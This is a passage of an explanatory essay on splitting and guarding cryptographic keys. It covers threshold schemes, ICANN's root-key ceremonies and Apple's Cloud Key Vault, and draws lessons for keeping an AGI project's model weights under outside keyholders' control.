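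The secret key is still 4, so the public key, which anyone may use to encrypt, is 2⁴ = 16. To encrypt the message 9, a sender picks a random exponent, say 3, and computes two numbers. The first is 2³ = 8. The second is 9 × 16³, which leaves a remainder of 18. Someone who knew the secret key would compute 8⁴, which leaves a remainder of 2, and divide 18 by it to get 9.

Keyholders 1 and 2 can do the same without learning that the key is 4. Keyholder 1 raises 8 to the power of her share, 7, and announces the remainder, 12. Keyholder 2 raises 8 to the power of 10 and announces 3. The multipliers 2 and −1 now act as exponents, so anyone can compute 12² ÷ 3 = 48, which leaves a remainder of 2. Dividing 18 by 2 gives the message. In practice, each keyholder also attaches a proof that the announced number is correct, so that cheating can be detected.

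With numbers this small, an observer could find keyholder 1's share by trying every exponent. With the much larger numbers used in practice, no publicly known method does this on an ordinary computer in a useful time. Shamir's sharing stays secret whatever anyone discovers, but threshold decryption stays secret only while this mathematical problem stays hard, which matters for a lock that is supposed to last for decades.

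Keyholders can also sign a message jointly, which would let a project build machines that obey only instructions carrying a valid signature. In the common Schnorr signature, the signer computes *r* + *cx*, where *x* is the secret key, *r* is a random number used once and *c* comes from the message. Suppose *c* is 2 and *r* is 5, divided into shares of 6 and 7 for the first two keyholders. Again taking remainders after division by 11, keyholder 1 computes 6 + 2 × 7 = 20, which becomes 9, and keyholder 2 computes 7 + 2 × 10 = 27, which becomes 5. Combining these as before gives 2 × 9 − 5 = 13, which becomes 2. A single signer with the whole key would get the same answer, since 5 + 2 × 4 is also 13. Real protocols add steps that stop one signer from choosing a random number after seeing the others'.

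### A key that no member has seen

A group can also do without the dealer. In the version Helios uses, each trustee picks a secret number and publishes the matching public key, and the system multiplies the public keys together. The secret key for the election is the sum of the trustees' numbers, which nobody ever computes. *REACTIVE*, a paper on trustees in elections by Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira, notes that this takes only a few lines of code, so an expert can check them during the ceremony. But the method needs every trustee's number, which makes it more fragile than a single key. The paper describes a simple remedy for three trustees sitting around a table. Each gives a copy of her key to the person on her left, so that any two of them have all three keys.

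In the general method, every member acts as a dealer. Suppose the three keyholders choose the lines 1 + 5*x*, 6 + 2*x* and 8 + 7*x*. Each sends every other member the height of her line at that member's position. Keyholder 1 ends up with 6 from her own line, 8 from the second and 4 from the third. These add up to 18, which leaves 7 after dividing by 11. This is the same share as before, because the three lines add up to 4 + 3*x*. Nobody has seen the secret, 4, and no member could have worked it out alone.

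This only works if the members commit to their contributions before they see anyone else's. A member who goes last can choose a secret key, calculate the matching public key, and publish whatever number makes the group's total equal it. She then knows the group's secret key, and the others have no real share in it. The usual defence is to make each member prove that she knows the secret behind her own contribution. Experts can miss this weakness. Benaloh and colleagues showed that one published election protocol allowed two conspirators in a 3-of-3 scheme to take complete control of the key while all the third member's checks passed. The designers of Belenios, another voting system, had cited that protocol as the basis for theirs, but had added a proof that happened to prevent the attack.

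### Refreshing and replacing shares

A thief who steals one share this year and another next year can open a 2-of-3 lock. To prevent this, the keyholders can periodically change all the shares while keeping the key the same. Rafail Ostrovsky and Yung, the trustee who later lost his key, introduced the underlying idea in 1991.

The members add a random line whose height at *x* = 0 is zero, for example 5*x*. They build it jointly, so that no one knows all of it. Its heights are 5, 10 and 4, which turn the old shares of 7, 10 and 2 into 1, 9 and 6. The new shares still give 2 × 1 − 9 = −7, which leaves 4. A thief who combines keyholder 1's old share with keyholder 2's new one gets 2 × 7 − 9 = 5 instead of 4. But the old shares still work with one another, so the keyholders must delete them. Two keyholders who secretly keep theirs can recover the key at any time.

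The remaining members can also replace a lost share. In the original example, keyholders 1 and 2 can extend their line to *x* = 3 and recover the missing share, 2, although a careful protocol hides their own shares in the process. They can admit a new member in the same way, or exclude an old one by refreshing everyone else's share. Each of these operations takes at least *k* working shares. IACR needed three and had two, so it could not replace the lost one.

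The power to replace keyholders needs as much protection as the key. Benaloh and colleagues describe a design in which an administrator coordinates the secure devices that hold the shares and can declare that one has failed. They acknowledge that the administrator might do this dishonestly to exclude a working device. If an AGI project's chief executive could declare keyholders missing and nominate their successors, she could gain control of enough shares to meet the threshold over a few years, without breaking any cryptography.

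### Calculating lockout and capture

The choice of *k* and *n* sets the risk of lockout against the risk of capture. Suppose each keyholder independently loses a share with probability *q*, and a leader can corrupt each one with probability *c*. Lockout occurs if more than *n* − *k* shares are lost, and capture occurs if at least *k* keyholders are corrupt. If C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* people from *n*, the probabilities are:

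- **Lockout:** the sum of C(*n*, *i*) × *q*^*i* × (1 − *q*)^(*n* − *i*), for *i* from *n* − *k* + 1 to *n*.
- **Capture:** the sum of C(*n*, *i*) × *c*^*i* × (1 − *c*)^(*n* − *i*), for *i* from *k* to *n*.

In a 2-of-3 scheme, lockout happens when exactly two shares or all three are lost. With *q* = 5%, its probability is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725, or 0.73%. The table uses the same *q* and a *c* of 10%, both of which are invented.

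| Scheme | Lockout | Capture |
|---|---|---|
| One keyholder | 5% | 10% |
| 3-of-3 | 14.3% | 0.1% |
| 2-of-3 | 0.73% | 2.8% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.12% | 0.86% |
| 4-of-5 | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| 5-of-9 | 0.003% | 0.09% |

Requiring all three keys makes lockout nearly three times as likely as with a single keyholder. heise online's *WTF*, a news report on the election, described IACR's move to 2-of-3 as a slight weakening of security. With these figures, the move makes lockout about 20 times less likely and capture 28 times more likely. Readers commenting on Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (2025) noticed that the new rule lets two trustees collude, which IACR had required three keys to prevent. One reader suggested 3-of-5, which still requires three conspirators. It makes capture more likely than 3-of-3 does, because there are ten possible trios instead of one, but it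 can survive the loss of two shares.

Adding keyholders can reduce both risks at once, as moving from 3-of-3 to 5-of-9 does. But an organisation then has to find nine people who are competent, willing and independent of one another.

An election key has to last for weeks, whereas an AGI project might need its key for ten years. If each keyholder has a 5% chance of losing their share each year and nobody replaces lost shares, a 3-of-5 scheme has about a 32% chance of lockout within ten years. If the members replace lost shares at the end of each year, the chance falls to about 1.2%.

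### When keyholders fail together

These calculations assume that keyholders fail independently. Suppose there is also a 2% chance that a single event, such as a malicious update to software they all use, compromises every keyholder. The probability of capture in the 3-of-5 scheme becomes 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0086, or about 2.8%, more than three times the figure in the table. Moving to 5-of-9 reduces it only to 2.1%, because extra keyholders give no protection against the shared event. Adding a second software supplier would reduce the risk more than adding four keyholders.

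Shared employers are a common source of this risk. Minutes published by IACR (2025) show that all three original trustees, and the president who replaced one of them, sat on the association's board or held posts it had appointed them to. Such ties may be acceptable when electing a learned society's officers, but in 1991 similar ties among the holders of the Soviet nuclear codes undid much of the benefit of dividing the codes.

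Benaloh and colleagues found that trustees in real elections typically run identical software on equipment that someone else provides, and press the buttons they are told to press. In 2022, officials in Franklin County, Idaho, used a threshold scheme with ordinary citizens as trustees. The trustees' devices required their fingerprints, but the officials kept the devices in safes that the election administrator controlled, along with thumb drives holding copies of the keys. The Swiss postal service took more care with its part of the country's online voting system, spreading four keys over machines with four different operating systems. This protects against a flaw in any one operating system, but the teams running the machines all still seemed to work under the postal service's authority.

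The safe in Idaho also shows why organisers tend to undo the split. If a lost key ruins an election, voters are more likely to blame the organiser or the software supplier than a volunteer, so those two have a strong reason to keep copies of everything, even if they have no wish to read anyone's vote. An AGI project's security staff would be under much more pressure, since a lockout could destroy the company. If they quietly keep a full set of shares for emergencies, a chief executive who learns of it needs to persuade only them.

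### What splitting a key cannot do

Splitting a key does not protect copies of a model's weights made before they were encrypted. The weights are unencrypted while the project trains the model, and engineers may save versions on many machines. If the project then encrypts the final file and gives shares of the key to five outsiders, anyone with an old unencrypted copy can still use it without the key.

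The keyholders also don't control what happens after they have used the key. Because weights are large, a project would normally encrypt them with an ordinary file key and use the divided key to protect only the file key. Once three of five keyholders have released the file key, anyone who saves it can open that encrypted copy again without asking them. To prevent this, the project would have to re-encrypt the weights with a new key after each use and delete every older copy, which outsiders would have trouble verifying. A joint signature raises a similar problem, because an instruction that only approves "running the model" could be reused for many runs. Keyholders would need to sign for a particular machine, task and date, and the machine would have to enforce those limits.

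The keyholders also have to know what they are approving. Benaloh and colleagues think an election authority could probably ask its trustees for extra decryptions without anyone noticing. They propose giving the shares to secure hardware that records every use of the key and can prove afterwards what it did. Their devices would decrypt whatever the administrator submitted, so an improper request would succeed and auditors would discover it later. The prospect of discovery is a reasonable deterrent for an official who has to answer to voters and courts, but not for a leader trying to take over a state. The keyholders in an AGI project must therefore be able to examine a request and refuse it before anything is decrypted. One proposal for an international project would avoid unlocking the weights at all by dividing the model among the keyholders, who would run it jointly.

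## The internet's root key: sixteen years of multi-party control

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a California non-profit, coordinates the internet's names. Since 2010, people from outside ICANN have helped guard a key on which much of the internet relies. Under its normal rules, ICANN can use the key only when at least three of them take part. ICANN publishes the rules, the scripts and hours of video, so the public can study this divided key more closely than most. The normal procedure broke down twice in 2020, and ICANN replaced the key in October 2026.

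### What the key protects

When someone types a web address, a computer called a resolver, often run by their internet provider, looks up the matching numerical address in the domain name system (DNS). The original DNS had no strong way to prove that an answer was genuine, so an attacker could send a false one and lead the user to an impostor's site. Engineers later added digital signatures. Signatures in the root zone, the list at the top of the system, authenticate the keys of domains such as .org, and signatures in those domains authenticate the keys of the names beneath them. A resolver can check the whole chain starting from one public key it already trusts.

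That starting point is the root key-signing key (KSK). The American company Verisign signs the root zone every day with a separate working key, and the KSK signs only the short list of keys that are valid at the root, including Verisign's. The KSK can therefore stay offline in a safe for most of the year. Anyone who obtained its private half could sign a working key of their own and, if they could also intercept traffic, forge answers for any name that relies on these signatures.

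An ICANN affiliate called Public Technical Identifiers (PTI) operates the key, using ICANN's staff and buildings. It publishes many of its documents under the older name of its function, the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA).

### A signing ceremony

PTI has two equivalent sites, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia, and usually holds four signing ceremonies a year. It keeps the private key in hardware security modules (HSMs), tamper-resistant devices that can use a key without revealing it. It never connects the signing equipment to a network. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022), which PTI has since updated, sets out who holds what. A ceremony runs roughly as follows:

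1. A ceremony administrator and an internal witness, both trained staff, enter the safe room together. Neither can get in alone.
2. Two controllers open the two safes. One knows the combination to the safe that holds the HSMs, and the other knows the combination to the safe that holds the deposit boxes.
3. At least three "crypto officers", the outsiders, open their deposit boxes. Each box needs the officer's own key and a guard key that the administrator holds. Inside, in a tamper-evident bag, are the smart cards that activate an HSM.
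4. The officers insert their cards. The participants check that the list of keys to be signed really came from Verisign, for example by having a Verisign employee read out its digital fingerprint over a loudspeaker phone.
5. The HSM signs the lists for the next quarter, one for each ten-day period. Staff carry the results out on removable media.

This takes at least seven people in four roles. Each site has its own seven crypto officers, none of whom may be affiliated with PTI, ICANN or Verisign. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) sets the PIN for every card to 11223344. That recalls the eight zeros of the Minuteman panels, but here the protection comes from the boxes, the sealed bags and the people watching, not from keeping the number secret.

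Anyone can watch the ceremonies. For one held in February 2026, IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 60* provides a recording of the live broadcast, footage from three audit cameras, the script with notes made on the day, the machines' logs and a copy of the operating system used for signing. The officers can follow each step in the script, so they understand what they are approving better than election trustees who press the buttons they are told to.

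PTI's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) puts the chance of finding enough colluders at less than one in a million, assuming that 5% of the trusted people are dishonest. The figure is easy to reproduce. The chance that at least three of seven officers are dishonest is about 0.38%. If two people hold each of the four staff positions (administrator, witness and the two controllers), each position has a 9.75% chance (1 − 0.95²) of including at least one dishonest person. The chance of having enough dishonest officers and a dishonest person in every staff position is therefore 0.0038 × 0.0975⁴, or about one in three million.

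But this calculation assumes that everyone decides independently, and the staff answer to the same management. If management orders them all to cooperate, the four staff positions add no protection and the figure rises to 0.38%, or about 1 in 270. Even that figure assumes that the staff cannot get at the officers' cards without the officers.

### The recovery shares

A second group of outsiders guards against the loss of the key. PTI keeps encrypted backups of the KSK and has split the key that decrypts them among seven recovery key share holders, any five of whom can reconstruct it. These holders would be needed if every HSM failed. For the newer HSMs, five crypto officers can also do this job.

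The higher threshold for recovery makes sense because recovery holders rarely have to act and PTI cannot watch their shares, which they keep near home in bank deposit boxes or similar places. Crypto officers take part in routine work, in PTI's building and on camera, so a threshold of three keeps the work going when some cannot travel. Recovery holders must prove once a year that they still have their shares. Even five of them together could not rebuild the KSK without one of the encrypted backups that PTI keeps in its own facilities.

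A recovery holder physically holds the share itself, whereas a crypto officer holds only the key to a box inside PTI's safe.

Members of both groups have to be replaced from time to time. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies* shows that PTI replaced several crypto officers in 2022, and that it replaced two recovery holders and reissued their cards in April 2024. Regular replacement keeps the risk of lockout low, but PTI's own security team maintains the list of holders and organises the handovers. Under the 2022 procedure, the outsiders had no contract obliging them to attend.

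### A jammed safe and a pandemic

On 11 February 2020, the day before a ceremony in El Segundo, technicians were replacing the locks on the two safes because the manufacturer was retiring the old model. They replaced the first without trouble, but the second lock failed and the safe would not open. IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) announced the next day that the contents were safe and that the ceremony could move to Virginia if necessary.

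APNIC's *Drilling for the KSK* (2020) is one crypto officer's account of what followed. Three officers, the minimum, were able to stay for a few more days. A certified locksmith drilled through the safe, as the manufacturer recommended, but the job took two days instead of a few hours. According to The Register's *Internet root keymasters must think they're cursed*, the drilling lasted 20 hours, while staff took turns guarding the room. It was the first delay to a ceremony in ten years. The group held the ceremony on the evening of Saturday 15 February. Nobody needed the new signatures until 1 April, so internet users noticed nothing.

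Two months later the equipment worked, but the people could not travel. In late March, Kim Davies, the head of PTI, told a mailing list of DNS operators that he was planning a ceremony with about six staff and no outsiders. The staff would use three officers' cards, which they would get either by having the officers send in the keys to their deposit boxes or by drilling the boxes. Davies wrote that PTI had designed its buildings with staff-only ceremonies in mind, and that the officers, vendors and auditors broadly supported the plan. Sergey Myasoedov replied that using the cards without the officers present would "shatter confidence" in the whole model.

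Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* reported that ICANN's board discussed four options. One was to stop signing the root, which the board thought could cause widespread outages. On 16 April the board approved the staff-only ceremony. Four officers wrapped their keys in opaque material, sealed them in tamper-evident bags and posted them to California. Staff held the ceremony on 23 April in El Segundo instead of Virginia. They acted in the officers' place while the officers followed online.

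The staff also signed enough material for nine months instead of three. In February 2021 they signed for another nine months and did not hold the next ceremony until October. PTI stored the extra signatures and released them to Verisign as they fell due. If an officer had lost confidence in PTI in the summer of 2020, withholding cooperation would therefore have had no real effect until the following spring. Signing in advance protects against a lockout, but it leaves the outsiders without a veto until the signatures run out.

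### Whether the outsiders could have refused

If the officers had refused to send their keys in April 2020, PTI could have drilled the boxes, and its current rules still provide for this. If the officers cannot attend and the signatures are about to expire, IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) instructs staff to film the event and drill any box they cannot open with a key. If neither site is accessible, staff are to make a temporary key in another HSM elsewhere. The practice statement also permits "variances" from its security controls in a disaster, with management's consent, and a committee of PTI and ICANN representatives can amend the statement.

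PTI has good reason to have these emergency rules, but they mean that the three-of-seven threshold does not physically bind the operator. The safes belong to the operator, whom the officers are supposed to check, much as the Minuteman codes were kept in the launch centres they were supposed to restrain.

The officers do make it hard for PTI to open their boxes secretly, because the officers, the auditors and anyone watching the next broadcast would see the drilled locks and torn bags. An override without a good excuse would damage trust in the signatures, and the operators of the world's resolvers choose for themselves whether to rely on the key. Myasoedov's objection shows that people in the field were thinking about this risk. It is less clear that the risk decided the matter, because The Register attributed the choice of posted keys over drilling to the trouble with the safe in February.

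Neither episode tested the system against a dishonest operator, because in both cases the staff and the outsiders wanted to keep the internet running. Sixteen years without a known misuse is reassuring about accidents and lone insiders, but it is much weaker evidence of what would happen if ICANN's leaders wanted a false signature, or if the American government, which has jurisdiction over both sites, demanded one.

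An AGI project that copied this design would have a further problem, because outsiders would learn of a breach only after it happened. Resolver operators could respond to a forged root signature by installing a new key. But if a project's leaders drilled open a box, decrypted the model weights and copied them, nobody could be sure of getting the copy back. The outsiders should therefore hold the shares themselves, as the recovery holders do.

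### Replacing the key

Losing the root key would be disruptive but recoverable, unlike losing the key to encrypted weights. Verisign always has at least 33 days of signatures left when a ceremony is due. If PTI discovered at a ceremony that the key was permanently lost, it would publish a new one within 48 hours and give resolver operators at least 30 days to install it. Resolvers that missed the change would stop working until someone updated them.

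PTI normally changes the key gradually, in a process called a rollover. It adds the new public key to the root's list of keys and signs the list with the old key. A resolver that sees the new key on the list for 30 days starts to trust it automatically. PTI later switches to signing with the new key, and after a further period it marks the old key as revoked and destroys the private half. PTI can postpone or reverse every stage before the revocation. At the February 2026 ceremony, for example, the participants also signed a spare set of lists in case PTI needed to go back a stage.

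The first rollover was scheduled for 2017, but ICANN postponed it for a year because its measurements of how many resolvers were ready were too noisy, according to an ICANN timeline published on nog.fi. It took place on 11 October 2018. APNIC Labs noted that ICANN had since heard of only two internet providers with outages that the rollover might have caused.

The second replacement was even slower. PTI meant to replace the key in 2021, but the officers could not travel. In 2023 it generated a new key and then abandoned it because the HSMs that held it had reached the end of their supported life. It generated another on new hardware in April 2024 and added it to the root's list of keys in January 2025. By July 2026, more than 95% of the resolvers that send in data had adopted it, according to ICANN.

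The new key began signing on 11 October 2026. Four days later, ICANN announced that the change had gone as planned and that it was looking into reports of some affected systems, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026) by JPRS, the Japanese domain registry. The known problems were small. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* describes a mail administrator whose older servers could no longer look up signed domains, and the owner of an ASUS router whose built-in software recognised only the old key. PTI plans to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027 and delete it in April.

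The router is a small example of a device whose trusted key cannot be changed. Nobody attacked it, and its software ran as programmed. It failed because that key had been retired.

### When the algorithm ages

Cryptographic locks also weaken over time as people find better ways to break them. APNIC's *Rolling the root key* (2026) explains that the October rollover replaced the key but not the algorithm. The root still uses RSA, whose security depends on the difficulty of finding the two prime factors of a very large number, in this case one 2,048 binary digits long. IANA's policy requires a key strong enough for its expected period of use, currently about five years, but the outgoing key signed the root for eight.

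A longer key takes longer to break only by the methods its designers know. Factoring a 2,048-bit number takes about a billion times as much work as factoring a 1,024-bit one, by the usual formula for the number field sieve, the best published factoring method. Faster software will not make up that difference, but a better method might.

The next rollover is due to change the algorithm as well as the key. ICANN (2026) has proposed moving the root from RSA to ECDSA, a signature method based on elliptic curves, partly because its signatures are shorter. Domain Brief reports that PTI will generate the new key in 2027 and retire RSA in 2029, with both keys signing in between. A large quantum computer could break both ECDSA and RSA, so the root will probably need another algorithm change later.

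### Changing a lock without giving it away

The root's operators can move to a new algorithm over several years because resolvers accept updates. An AGI project that built a device to obey a single unchangeable key would not have this option. If someone broke the key's algorithm, they could forge the keyholders' approval, and nobody could repair the device.

Replacing a key protects signatures better than it protects encrypted files. Once PTI has revoked an old signing key, up-to-date resolvers ignore anything signed with it. But a thief who copies a project's encrypted weights today can keep the file until someone finds a way to decrypt it, and the project cannot re-encrypt the stolen copy. Splitting the file's key by Shamir's method does not remove this risk, because a thief who breaks the cipher does not need the key. A cautious project could encrypt the weights twice with unrelated algorithms,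 so that a thief would need to break both.

Anyone who can change a lock can also remove it, so a project's leaders should not hold that power alone. The root's rollover method suggests a way to share it. The new key must appear in a public list signed with the old key, and resolvers wait 30 days before trusting it. If outside keyholders controlled a project's old key, its leaders could not install their own replacement, and the waiting period would give partners time to object.

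This works only while the old key is secure. After a sudden break, an attacker could forge the old key's approval of a new one and wait out the 30 days. The keyholders would have to replace the key before such a break, or build in a reserve key from the start that uses a different algorithm. They would also have to guard the reserve key as carefully as the first, since either could open the lock.

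## Apple's Cloud Key Vault: destroying the administrators' access

Apple's Cloud Key Vault is a set of machines that guard backups of customers' passwords. Apple wrote the vault's rules into the machines' software, then destroyed the smart cards its staff would have needed to change that software. This left Apple much less freedom than ICANN, which can drill open its own safes in an emergency and replace the root key when it ages. The vault is the clearest case in actual use of a company destroying its own power to change a rule. *Behind the Scenes with iOS Security* (Krstić, 2016), presented at the Black Hat hacker convention by Apple's head of security engineering, describes the design.

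### A limit of ten guesses

iCloud Keychain syncs a customer's passwords and card numbers across her devices. Apple also offers a backup in case she loses all her devices at once. Her phone encrypts the backup with a strong random key, then locks that key with a code she can remember, usually the phone's passcode. The passcode is the weak point because there are only a million six-digit codes, and a computer making 1,000 guesses a second would try them all in about 17 minutes. An Apple employee, a hacker or a police force with a court order could do this with a copy of the locked key.

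The vault prevents it by allowing guesses only inside hardware security modules. The phone puts the backup key, some data for checking the passcode and a maximum number of failures into an "escrow record", which only the HSMs can open. Apple's *Escrow security for iCloud Keychain* describes how a customer gets her passwords back:

1. She signs in with her Apple Account password and answers a text message sent to her registered phone number.
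2. She enters her passcode on the new device. The device proves to the HSMs that the passcode is right without sending it to Apple.
3. Each HSM in the group checks that she has not used up her attempts. If a majority agree, the group opens the record and sends the contents to her device.
4. After several failures the record locks, and she has to call Apple Support to get more attempts. After the tenth failure the HSMs destroy the record, and the backup is gone for good.

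Apple's staff can therefore guess a customer's code, but only up to the limit. If customers chose six-digit codes at random, ten guesses per record would open about one record in 100,000. An insider who tried this on a million records would open about ten and destroy nearly all the rest, which would be hard to hide. People often choose obvious codes, so the insider's actual success rate would be higher.

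Apple groups the HSMs in fives so that customers don't lose their backups when one machine breaks. All five hold the same private key, so if each kept a separate count of failed guesses, an attacker who controlled the network could isolate them and make ten guesses at each, or 50 in all. Apple therefore requires a majority for every attempt. Any two groups of three share at least one machine, and its count includes the earlier failures. In Krstić's example, one HSM collects the others' counts, which stand at 4, confirms that a majority agrees and then has them all move to 5.

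### The blender

The HSMs enforce the limit in software, and they accept new software if it carries the right signature, so anyone able to sign could load a program that ignores the limit and tries every passcode. Signing required a quorum of administrators' smart cards. Apple created the cards in a ceremony when it set up the vault, sealed them in tamper-evident bags and gave them to three organisations within the company, which kept them in separate safes.

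Before the vault went into service, members of all three organisations met in a secure facility and compared the serial numbers on the bags and cards. They attested that the card carriers had witnessed the cards' creation, that nobody had made any others, that the bags had stayed sealed and that these were the original cards. Then they ran the cards through a blender. The final attestation was that nobody had used the cards to sign any other software the HSMs would load, and that Apple knew of no other way to change the software. According to Apple's guide, the HSMs delete the private key if anyone tries to alter the software or access the key, much as some proposed AI chips would disable themselves when opened.

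Apple did all this before the vault held any customer's data. At that point an employee had little to gain from keeping a card, and a government had no records to demand. An AGI project could follow the same order, because its leaders would find it easier to give up control of an empty device than of one that already holds a very capable model.

Without administrator access, Apple cannot repair the software. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, wrote on his blog, Cryptography Engineering, that if it contained a bug, Apple could only wipe all the HSMs and start over. This would be embarrassing but bearable for Apple. Customers would get a message that their escrow record was lost, and anyone with a working device could make a new backup from it. Only people who had lost all their devices and not yet recovered their passwords would permanently lose those passwords.

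### The dispute of 2016

The vault soon became evidence in an argument about police access to encrypted data. The FBI wanted technology companies to provide "exceptional access", a way for investigators with a warrant to get around encryption. In 2015, security researchers including Green, Bellovin and Benaloh had warned against this in a report, *Keys Under Doormats*.

In *Apple at BlackHat*, an article for the website Lawfare, Tait (2016) argued that Apple had unknowingly refuted what Tait considered the group's best technical objection, that nobody knew how to keep a very valuable key in regular use without hackers or insiders stealing or misusing it. Many privacy advocates added that a design which looked sound on paper would probably fail at scale. Tait argued that Apple had now built such a system and that it worked at scale. Tait also thought the design raised a new legal problem.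 A company that receives a court order may reply that it doesn't have the data or the key, but Apple could reply that the data was in its own computer and that it had deliberately locked itself out. Tait called this "autonomous non-administrable code" and asked whether a court could order a company to disarm it.

Green replied that Apple had spent enormous resources on locking itself out, whereas an access scheme has to let someone in. Anyone with a role in such a scheme could misuse it, a danger Apple had avoided by removing its own access. Customers could also choose whether to trust the vault, but a compulsory scheme would give them no choice.

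Bellovin's *Does Apple's Cloud Key Vault Answer the Key Escrow Question?* (2016) argued that giving the police access would mean keeping the cards, and that someone would then have to guard them in storage and in use, decide who may use them and deal with requests from other countries. Apple had avoided all of this by destroying the cards in a blender. Bellovin also doubted the HSMs, which are computers running complicated software. If they had a flaw, thieves might exploit it without Apple ever knowing.

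The *Keys Under Doormats* group replied jointly in September. *Apple's Cloud Key Vault, Exceptional Access, and False Equivalences* (Specter, Abelson and colleagues, 2016) described how Apple would have to change the vault. The HSMs would need to accept decryption commands signed with a second key, and someone would have to use that key for every police request. Frequent use makes theft or misuse much more likely, as thefts of Bitcoin wallets and of a chip company's signing keys had shown. Apple also sells phones in more than a hundred countries, which would not trust one another with the key. The group said it had never denied that engineers could store a valuable key, only that they could safely store one that another party had to use repeatedly. It also stated that the vault contained no private key belonging to Apple.

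Tait (2016) pointed out in *Apple's Cloud Key Vault and Secure Law Enforcement Access* that the last statement was a mistake. The blender destroyed the means of changing the software, but the private key that opens every escrow record stays in the HSMs until Apple retires them. Tait then sketched an "Access Key Vault" for the police. Each phone would carry its own decryption key, encrypted so that only this vault could unlock it, and investigators would therefore need the phone in their hands. The vault would log every request permanently. Ideally, several organisations would each hold part of the key, so that any of them could examine an order and refuse it. Tait considered this much safer than the alternative of police hacking into phones.

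In their final reply, *Exceptional Access*, Landau, Abelson and colleagues (2016) objected that such a vault would become a target because it could open any phone its user had seized. They added that a government could coerce a technician or force Apple to hand over a vault, and that China might insist on having its own. They asked Tait for a design detailed enough to test.

Tait was right about the private key. Krstić's slides list it, and the vault's security depends on the HSMs never revealing it. If the HSMs are as secure as Apple believes, Apple has shown that a company can use a valuable key every day without giving its own staff access to it.

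But the critics were right that this does not carry over to police access. Apple's vault checks whether a passcode matches, which a machine can do alone. A machine can't judge whether a warrant is lawful, so a person has to, and the vault must then accept that person's key. Destroying the administrators' cards does nothing to prevent misuse of this second key. Tait's log and divided control would make misuse harder to commit and to hide, but a government with power over all the organisations involved could still get in.

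An AGI project would need something closer to Tait's vault than to Apple's, because its keyholders would have to keep approving new uses of the model, and deciding whether a use is acceptable takes judgment. Even if the project permanently fixed the number of signatures required, it would still depend on the people who sign.

### Binding a device and binding its owner

Apple's commitment covers only the HSMs it has already installed, and it does not require Apple to keep using them. Apple can build new HSMs with different software and keep the cards instead of destroying them. It also writes the phone software that determines which vault a customer's phone uses. Each phone has a built-in certificate that identifies genuine vaults, and an update could add one for a weaker vault. A commenter on Green's post pointed out that an update could more simply send the passcode elsewhere when the customer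 types it.

The lock therefore protects old records better than new ones. If Apple's leaders changed their minds, they could open the records of everyone who kept updating, but still not the record of a customer who lost her phone last year and never installed the new software. Similarly, suppose an AGI project seals its current model in a device that runs it only with outside approval. The leaders still have the staff, data and chips to train a successor and keep it out of the device. If training takes four months, the device binds them for only about that long.

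Apple's case in China shows how an owner can keep its promise about one set of machines while installing another. In 2018 Apple moved its Chinese customers' iCloud data to a Chinese operator, as new regulations there required. *Apple's unholy compromises in China* (Hackett, 2021) summarised a New York Times investigation which found that China had refused the French HSMs Apple normally used for iCloud keys. Apple built its own key-storing devices instead, from older iPhone software and Apple TV hardware. It is unclear why China refused the French HSMs, or whether the change affected the Cloud Key Vault, which protects only part of what iCloud stores. Apple said it had never compromised its users' security in China and, in a statement quoted by Data Center Dynamics, that it kept control of the encryption keys.

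### What outsiders could check

Green had raised the question three years earlier in *Apple in China* (Cryptography Engineering, 2018). Chinese customers apparently still had iCloud Keychain, so either the Chinese government could not read some of their data or Apple had weakened their vault. Green suspected nothing improper, but Apple had published too little about the change for him to tell which was true.

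The original vault has a similar problem. To rely on Apple's promise, an outsider would have to know that no other copy of the cards existed and that the HSMs were running the software Krstić described. The evidence about the cards consists of statements by Apple employees. Several people from three organisations would have had to lie, which is some protection, but they had the same employer. Green called the ceremony impressive overall, though it "isn't quite foolproof". Another of his readers asked why Apple couldn't create a new set of cards. Krstić answered that Apple knew of no other way to load software, which doesn't prove that there is none.

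Filming the blender would not have proved that the administrators' access was gone either, since a duplicate card made earlier would survive. An outside witness would have to watch the cards being created and make sure that nobody opened the bags before the cards were destroyed. The witness would also need a way to confirm which software was in the HSMs at the end. Researchers can examine a phone's software to find out which vault it trusts, but not what program the vault runs. An AGI project's partners should therefore insist on attending from the start, as ICANN's outside officers do, because they cannot reconstruct the evidence afterwards.

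### A flaw outside the vault

In January 2017 the security researcher Alex Radocea reported a serious flaw in iCloud Keychain to Apple. The flaw was in the part of the service that passes encrypted passwords between a customer's devices through Apple's servers, not in the vault. Each device is supposed to check a digital signature before trusting another. *Intercepting iCloud Keychain* (Radocea, 2017) showed that a 32-byte message giving a false length for one of its fields could cause an error that the software reported as success. An attacker who could intercept the traffic could then pose as one of the customer's devices and silently collect her passwords.

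Apple fixed this in March with ordinary updates for phones and Macs, according to *Details of Apple iCloud Keychain Flaw Emerge at Black Hat* (Kerner, 2017). It could do so because the faulty code was on customers' devices, which it could still update. A similar mistake in the vault's passcode check would have forced Apple to wipe the HSMs and ask customers to enrol again.

The flaw also let an attacker get the same passwords while bypassing the HSMs and the ten-guess limit. If an AGI project freezes less software, it will have fewer mistakes it can't fix, but its leaders will have more ways to get around the frozen part. Apple froze a small program with a simple job and kept control of everything around it, which suited its aim of resisting thieves and court orders. To constrain its own leaders, a project would have to freeze more software or give outsiders a say over updates to the rest.

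### Britain's demand

Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets the Home Secretary give a company a "technical capability notice", an order to maintain the ability to help with investigations. In February 2025 the Washington Post reported that Apple had received one. The notice concerned customers' encrypted iCloud data, especially data protected by Advanced Data Protection (ADP), an optional setting that keeps the keys to most of a customer's data only on the customer's devices. Apple could not hand over ADP-protected data even under a court order.

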